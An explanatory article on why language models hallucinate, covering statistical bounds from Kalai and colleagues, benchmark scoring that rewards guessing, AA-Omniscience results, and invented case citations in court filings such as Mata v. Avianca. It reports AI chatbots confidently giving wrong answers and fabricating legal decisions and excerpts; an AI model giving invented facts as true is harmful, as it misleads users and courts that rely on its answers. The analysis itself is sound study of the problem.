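Search is much less dependable when a rule has changed and old pages still outnumber new ones. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reports that, before the vote, a chatbot gave £7,500 as the limit above which political parties must declare a donation, although the limit had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. The same problem affects benefit rates, visa rules and medical guidelines, as well as rules that vary by region, events that are still unfolding, and claims that nobody has checked. In these cases, a user should open the source and check which place and period it covers.

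Search also makes a chatbot slower and more expensive to run. The extra model call would roughly double the wait for GPT-5.5 Instant, to about four seconds, not counting the web request. When Anthropic opened web search to developers in May 2025, it charged $10 per thousand searches, plus the price of the tokens. At that rate, a company whose chatbot answered a million questions a month and ran three searches for each would pay $30,000 a month for searches.

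Developers can save much of this by having the chatbot search only when necessary. The turnover formula for outdated facts could help them decide when to search, since a chatbot using it would look up benefit rates on the web regardless of the model's confidence in the figure.

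## Why models guess: a statistical explanation and a proposal for scoring tests

A chatbot can still write an answer when its web search finds nothing useful. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

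They argue that such errors have two sources. Learning to predict text makes a model invent certain kinds of facts, even if everything in its training data is true. Later training should correct this, but the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how tests score its models.

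### Judging a statement and writing one

A base model, which has learned only to predict text, rarely makes spelling mistakes but readily invents birthdays. To explain the difference, Kalai and colleagues link writing to a simpler task, deciding whether a statement is valid. If a model wrote only valid statements, people could use it to recognise them by checking which statements it was likely to write. So a model that is bad at recognising valid statements must write some false ones.

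To make this exact, they take a finite set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. "I don't know" counts as valid. Half the items in the judging test are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text. The other half are errors, all equally likely. The model marks a statement as valid if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then, as long as the training text contains no errors:

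error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Suppose the model misjudges 10% of the items, there are 100 possible errors for every valid statement, and *δ* is 0.02. Then at least 17% of what it writes must be false (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17). Real training text does contain errors, which should push the figure higher.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways a model can misjudge a statement. If it rates a false statement too highly, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice the statement's share of the test. It can also rate true statements too low, giving each a probability of no more than 1/|*E*|. If these make up a share *b* of the training text, they make up *b*/2 of the test. When a model imitates the training text well, about *b* of its output will also consist of statements with probabilities this low. True statements can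 fill at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that output, so the rest must be false.

The term *δ* measures how closely the model imitates the training text, as the difference between the share of the training text and the share of the model's output that lie above the line. Training tends to make *δ* small because, if the model gave too little probability to the statements above the line, raising all their probabilities slightly would reduce the average penalty that training minimises. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its output is so unlike ordinary text that *δ* is large, and the bound no longer implies that the model must make errors.

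### Facts that appear only once

No rule connects a person's name with a birthday, so a model has to learn birthdays one at a time. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it will be missing from the singleton rate:

singleton rate = questions answered exactly once in the training data / number of training examples

Suppose the data contain ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different little-known person. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next example will be new, and the estimate is good when there are far more than ten examples. About a fifth of future questions from the same mix should therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

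The model may remember the two little-known people well. They matter because a collection in which many facts appear only once probably leaves out many others.

For a birthday it has never seen, the model can do no better than a random date. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses a neat trick. The trained model cannot depend on answers that were missing from its data, so one can imagine drawing those answers at random after training has finished. This leads to a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

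error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples and *w* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the corrections other than *δ* total about 2 percentage points, so the model should be wrong at least 18% of the time. With more data, the bound gets closer to 20%. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with *δ* = 0 whose error rate is at most roughly the singleton rate, so nobody can prove a much stronger bound in this setting.

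A base model doesn't avoid these errors by abstaining, because it produces statements like "I don't know" only about as often as they appear in its training text. Obituaries give dates of birth, but few web pages state that the writer doesn't know someone's date of birth.

The central idea comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first released in 2023). They proved a similar bound for a setting without questions or abstentions. Good prediction and truthful writing are different goals, even though the same model can be used for both. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone's autocomplete should rate such sentences as likely because people often write them, but almost any particular one that a model makes up will be false.

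### Errors with other causes

The theorem gives no reason for a model to get a frequently repeated fact wrong. Most countries' capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But titles of books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages and in other people's references, and models have often made up fake ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store all the real titles accurately. A database of titles built from the same training data would be more accurate.

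The theorem also doesn't cover facts that follow rules. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one D. The theorem doesn't explain outdated answers either, because it assumes that facts don't change.

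Both papers reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable, though the word "must" in the earlier paper's title has encouraged it. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it answered only what those covered and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. A model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

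The mathematics rules out a model that imitates ordinary text closely, answers as often as people do, and never invents an arbitrary fact. To prevent such inventions, later training has to make the model imitate its training text less closely, by abstaining much more often than people do in that text. This raises *δ*, but it need not make the model's stated confidence less accurate.

### How tests reward guessing

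Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, it scores *p* points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so guessing raises its average score however small *p* is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten well-known tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors, so even there an invented answer may score higher than "I don't know".

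Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model received the questions first in the ordinary way, and then with a statement that only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
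| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The second half of the table suggests that GPT-5-mini could answer at least as many questions correctly, but declined to answer when it was unsure. Declining was usually the right choice. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were correct. Of the answers it gave without being told to guess, 43% were correct.

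This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess. Nobody has trained two versions of a model at the scale of a leading product, one to do well on ordinary tests and the other on tests that penalise errors, and compared them. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a cautious model despite its lower score. Users may also prefer a product that always answers. Either test scores or user preference could explain why the chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining questions.

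### A penalty that depends on the required confidence

The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and score each response as follows:

- correct answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −*t*/(1 − *t*)

If the probability of being right is *p*, the average score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, which the *Nature* version corrects.) A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it will gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it would lose 0.6 points on average, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

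Several national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers. So have specialised tests such as AA-Omniscience, which measures how often current models answer wrongly when they could have abstained. Kalai and colleagues want the question itself to state the penalty. They also want the tests that already dominate the rankings to adopt it, since a few extra tests of hallucination will have little influence by comparison.

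Stating the penalty for wrong answers matters because how readily a model should guess depends on its use. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for the weight a lift can carry could kill someone. When the penalty isn't stated, a model that rarely guesses scores better at high penalties and one that often guesses scores better at low penalties. Including the penalty in the question means that one model can, in principle, score best at every level.

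The scheme works better for questions whose answers are either right or wrong, such as a person's birthday. It is harder to apply to a biography that contains forty correct claims and two false ones, or to a reply such as "probably in the 1970s", which is neither a full answer nor an abstention. Users also rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be, so a model that learns to abstain when a test states a penalty for wrong answers might still guess when a user's question doesn't mention one.

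### How models respond to a stated penalty

A penalty for wrong answers can help only if the model's confidence tends to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, its best policy at a threshold of 0.75 is to decline every question. It would then make no errors, but it would also be useless.

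Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple check in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". The table compares plain accuracy on ordinary questions with the average score when the prompt states a threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to losing a point for each error.

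| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its penalised score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Telling the models about the threshold also raised their penalised scores by itself. When the researchers applied the same penalty without announcing it, Grok 4 scored 0.02 and GPT-5 scored 0.05.

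The models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and did not abstain enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

A model's response to a threshold can also depend on the wording. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that instructions written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. A low abstention rate may therefore result from the model misinterpreting the instructions rather than from a complete inability to judge whether its answers are right.

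None of these experiments trained a model under the new scoring. They show that existing models adjust in the right direction when prompted to, but not nearly enough.

### Signals of familiarity inside a model

Researchers have found signals inside language models that could improve abstention. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's hidden states into simpler patterns. Some of these patterns indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed whether the chat version of the model declined to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so chat training seems to have made use of a signal that already existed.

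Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes circuits in the model that distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names and so determine whether it answers. Hallucinations can occur when these circuits misfire, plausibly because a model can recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. For example, it may have read a scientist's name many times without ever reading the scientist's birthday.

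Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how such signals affect the decision to answer in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Before the model writes anything, they compare the scores it gives to possible first tokens:

margin = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model is leaning towards answering, and the sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

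They traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that favour abstaining act in later layers than those that favour answering, and are often too weak to reverse the decision. A small program that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did.

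That is encouraging for the scoring proposal, because it gives training a useful signal to strengthen. But the questions came from sets in which the answer is missing from a supplied text or doesn't exist. It may be much easier for a model to detect that a passage leaves out a date than to detect that a date it recalls is wrong.

### When a common association overrides the evidence

Models give some wrong answers even though they have the facts they need. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. Short distances usually go with walking in the training text, but the car has to be at the car wash.

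Their explanation is that two associations compete, a common one that leads to the wrong answer and a rarer one that leads to the right answer. Under their assumptions, the odds are roughly:

P(wrong) / P(right) ≈ (*f*₁ / *f*₂) × (*c*₁ / *c*₂)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are how often the common and the rare association occur in training, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are how reliably each produces its own answer. If the common association is ten times as frequent and the two are equally reliable, the wrong answer is ten times as likely as the right one. The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt does not favour either association, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues accept that strong evidence in the prompt can counteract the common association's advantage.

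Their experiments are more informative. In each of 2,925 questions, a model read a description that fitted two similar scientists, then a fact that ruled one out, and had to choose between the names. Without web access, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading. More reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2.

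The researchers also asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist. For 61% of the errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with little reasoning, it answered both questions correctly. No model got both wrong for more than 5.5% of its errors. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

In another 500 questions about everyday choices, the prompt included the deciding fact. One question was whether to tow a trailer to its brake test or walk there without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, so models can answer wrongly even when the evidence is in the prompt.

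It is less clear that frequency is the cause. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the better known of the two, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply favored famous names. A narrower association, between a scientist and a particular prize or university, could still be responsible, but Hu and colleagues could not count how often each one occurs because they had no access to the training data.

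These errors are harder to prevent with confidence thresholds than a wrong guess at a forgotten birthday. On a small Llama model's answers to the scientist questions, three uncertainty-based methods did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58. A model that is confidently wrong will answer at any threshold and lose points. A method that compared the answers with both scientists' profiles had an AUROC of 0.99, but it needs a reliable source for the facts.

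## AA-Omniscience: a factual test that penalises wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, already uses much of the scoring that Kalai and colleagues propose. It deducts one point for a wrong answer, which is their penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.5. The test now makes up 15% of the company's Intelligence Index, a well-known ranking, so developers who want to top that ranking have a reason to train their models to abstain.

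### How the questions are made and graded

The test is closed-book. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

GPT-5 also revised questions that had more than one possible answer. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a question about a Privy Council case from 2020. It removed other questions, such as one about when a page of Python documentation was last edited. The researchers then tried the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the test difficult.

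The prompt asks for a short answer and states that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly, but it doesn't give the size of the penalty. A second model grades the reply. One question asks for the energy content of a ton of coal coke to one decimal place, and the correct figure is 24.8 million British thermal units. A reply of "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as declining. A reply that says the answer is unknown to the model but names two possibilities also counts as declining, even if one is right.

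Version 1.1, from October 2026, has only 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected unclear ones and added new ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower because the easy questions are gone, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

### Three numbers with two denominators

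The test reports three results:

- accuracy = right answers / all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)
- net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Accuracy and net score are calculated over all questions, but the hallucination rate covers only those the model didn't answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, and is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are wrong.

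In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum reasoning effort has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so the model answers 68 − 46 = 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is 22/32, or about 69%.

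Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is *a* percent, then:

*a* − 0.11 × (100 − *a*) = 54

This gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of the questions answered wrongly.

| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partly right or declined | 10% | 37% |

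(The second column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Fable 5.1's rate is 69%, but about 24% of its answers are wrong, leaving out the partly right ones, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. By that definition, a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% would have right and wrong answers adding up to 142% of the total.

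The rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined to answer, and made no new mistakes. Its rate would rise from 69% (22/32) to 71% (22/31). The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%, so the model would get almost no credit for what it had learned.

Something similar happened between two real versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, on the original questions, accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose much less, from about 22% to 24%, but this was enough to cancel out the extra right answers and leave the net score unchanged.

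A very low rate can also be misleading. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest in the summer of 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion weights and probably knows few of the answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 48%.

### Which model suits which user

Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. This might be true for a programmer who can run a suggested command safely and see at once whether it works. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice for a solicitor's clerk who copies a filing deadline into a diary without checking it.

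Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. The two models would then score about 57 and 56. With the three-point penalty that matches a threshold of 0.75, Fable 5.1 would score about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 45. The models might answer differently if the prompt stated these penalties.

Caution is also more useful when the model can search, because the software can look up the questions the model declines. Suppose a system searches whenever the model doesn't give a full answer, and the search finds the right answer 80% of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon would then get about 88 questions per hundred right and Fable 5.1 would get 76. Fable 5.1 starts with more right answers, but the system would never look up the 22 questions per hundred that Fable 5.1 answered wrongly.

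These standings predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, either of which could change the order. With 3,000 questions, Fable 5.1's net score has a margin of error of about three points, so its two-point gap behind Claude Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's six-point lead over Opus 5.5 is probably real. Fable 5.1's score also includes some answers from older Claude models, because Anthropic passes them requests that trigger its safety filters.

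### What changed in a year

Results on the original 6,000 questions are a better measure of progress. Some of the shares below are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and net scores.

| Model | Standings | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 50% |
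| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Autumn 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 63% | 19% | 51% |

When the benchmark launched, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook Claude by answering more questions correctly, although its hallucination rate was no lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

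The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead lowered its hallucination rate by 38 percentage points while its accuracy hardly changed, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Its net score was 33. GPT-5.5 had slightly higher accuracy but scored only 20 in the spring standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, because it answered many more questions wrongly.

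OpenAI's models then became more cautious too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 38% to 19%. In Artificial Analysis' last standings on the original questions, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, followed by Fable 5.1 with 43.

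Claude Opus 5's net score was seven points higher than Opus 4.8's, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the newer model answers more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points.

Models have probably improved somewhat less than the table suggests. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for the models of 2025, which lowered those models' scores but not those of later models. Developers could also have trained on the 600 published questions. Scores also rose slightly when Artificial Analysis upgraded its grading models in August 2026, which may be why Fable 5 scored 40 when first tested in June but 43 later in the summer. None of these effects seems large enough to explain a rise in the best net score from 5 to 44. More recent training data can't explain much of it either, since fewer than 2% of the original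 questions were about facts first published in 2025.

### Size, reasoning effort and subject

Among open models, whose sizes are public, larger ones tend to have higher accuracy, but size does not reliably lower the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark launched, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it more often declined to answer.

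Claude 4.5 Haiku shows the trade-off in choosing a small model for its speed. In Jackson and colleagues' results, its hallucination rate was only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of questions wrongly, more than it got right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search, since they are relatively good at identifying when a search is needed.

More reasoning seems to help only a little. Claude Opus 5 got 61% right at maximum effort and 60% at the setting below, with net scores of 37 and 35. Fable 5.1's accuracy on version 1.1 also differs by one point between the same two settings. These comparisons don't show what happens at low effort, but GPT-5 was among the ten most accurate models at the benchmark's launch even at its minimal setting. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact or notice a contradiction, but it can't supply a fact that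 isn't in the weights. A user who needs a single fact quickly may therefore lose little by choosing a lower setting.

The best model also depends on the subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. So a hospital and a law firm might reasonably choose different models. However, domain scores are less certain than overall ones because each is based on fewer questions. If version 1.1's questions were divided equally among the domains, each would have 500, and Fable 5.1's margin of error in each would be about seven points.

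### Checking for leaked questions

If a model has seen a test's questions and answers in training, its score will overstate its wider knowledge. Artificial Analysis publishes some questions and keeps the rest private, so a model that has memorised the published ones should do better on those. When version 1.1 came out, the public and private scores of 86 models had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is the maximum. A leak that raised every model's public score by the same amount would not affect the correlation, but the public scores were on average 0.2 points lower than the private ones.

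The close match in scores is weaker evidence against leaks than it looks. The company had replaced the old public questions, so models had little chance to train on the new ones. For the original test, it also chose the public questions so that models would score about the same on both sets. The match therefore mainly shows that the public questions are representative. It will be more useful as a baseline, because a gap in later models' scores would suggest that they had trained on the public set.

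### Other measures of factual error

HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, is also closed-book. Half its questions test knowledge and half test reasoning. The prompt asks the model how confident it is, but Artificial Analysis's reported score counts only right answers. On the older version of the exam, Fable 5.1 scored 59.1% and Fable 5 scored 55.5%, but the two models had the same net score on AA-Omniscience. The reasoning questions must account for some of the difference between the two tests' results, but an accuracy score also would not show any increase in wrong answers.

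Developers' own figures can look far better because they measure something closer to everyday use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a major factual error in 4.8% of replies when the model reasoned first, down from 22% for its earlier model o3. The prompts were typical of what people ask ChatGPT, and the model could search the web. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert should be able to answer and doesn't allow the model to look anything up. On that test, GPT-5 at high effort answered about 49% of the questions wrongly. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate for, say, a tax adviser who asks difficult questions with search switched on.

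AA-Omniscience also tests only short answers to single questions, all in English and mostly based on sources from English-speaking countries. It doesn't measure how often a model misreports a document or adds false details to a long reply. HalluHard, which uses longer conversations, tests for some of these errors.

AA-Omniscience also deducts one point for every wrong answer, however serious the error. The grading instructions count "1.5" as wrong when the correct software version is "1.5.0", so that answer loses as much as a dangerous answer to a health question. Artificial Analysis built another test, with the legal AI company Harvey, that separates serious errors from minor ones. In that test, a model drafts legal documents from a case file, and other models check the drafts for claims that the file contradicts or doesn't support. One serious error of this kind reduces the score for the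 whole task to zero, while minor ones don't affect it. That is closer to how a law firm would judge the work, but it relies on a model to classify errors as serious, and the check doesn't cover whether the cases and statutes in the draft are real.

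## Invented citations in court filings and in long conversations

When lawyers cite a court decision, the judge assumes that it exists and supports their argument. Language models can invent decisions or cite real ones that don't support the argument. In the best-known example, from 2023, two New York lawyers filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. To avoid dismissal, Mata's lawyers needed earlier decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused that deadline.

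Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* describes how Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who had practised only in state courts, used ChatGPT to research a brief. Schwartz could not appear in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the argument.

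Schwartz and LoDuca did not withdraw the brief or explain it. In April the court, which had also searched for the cases, ordered the two lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and only began to admit the truth on 25 May.

One of the excerpts was from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It named three real judges and quoted earlier decisions, but its docket number belonged to another case, the passenger's first name changed partway through, and the text broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it, but relied on it anyway because he believed ChatGPT could not invent a case.

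Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He accepted that lawyers may use AI tools, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two had admitted the truth in March or April.

### A prosecutor's record in 2026

Invented citations still appear after three years of better models. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. The written record of the decision cited a 2024 case called *R v J* three times.

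According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), the CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers on 7 October, and they found that the case it cited did not exist. Eight days later the prosecutor said the citation was a mistake for *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The lawyers replied that the legal principles in the record could not be found in that case either.

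Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the boy's challenge. The judges reasoned that what mattered was whether the principles themselves were wrong in law, and they had already rejected the criticisms of those principles.

The judgment doesn't mention AI. The Guardian understood that the false case came from an AI summary in an internet search, but the CPS confirmed only that the error came from online research. If the newspaper is right, the prosecutor may not have opened a chatbot, since search engines now show generated text alongside their links.

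### What the court database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases from around the world. It had 2,334 entries on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, an opponent's accusation is not enough. Fake citations with no link to AI don't count. The *R v J* judgment is therefore a borderline case.

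In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that a public tracker had identified 1,598 American court cases by June 2026, but that must be the worldwide total. Charlotin's database had 1,545 entries from all countries on 4 June, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and 1,633 later that month, according to freeCodeCamp's *That's embarrassing*. Even on 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill found only 1,492 American entries out of 2,184. At that proportion, the American total in June would have been about 1,100.

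Even the correct total says little about how often models invent cases, because an invention has to get through several stages before it becomes an entry:

entries = filings written with AI × share in which an invention survives the writer's checks × share that somebody detects × share that a court discusses in a decision × share that reach the database

If three times as many people write filings with AI and the share submitted with an invented citation halves, the number of entries still rises by 50%. Something like this probably happened in the United States, where Vaquill counted 14 entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Models improved over those years, but many more people used them, and judges and opposing lawyers learned what to look for.

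The last two shares differ between countries. American court records are easier to search than most, which helps explain why they supply 68% of the entries. In Britain, many lower-court decisions are never published. Totals also depend on the counting rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 by searching published judgments, a total that also covers AI-written witness statements.

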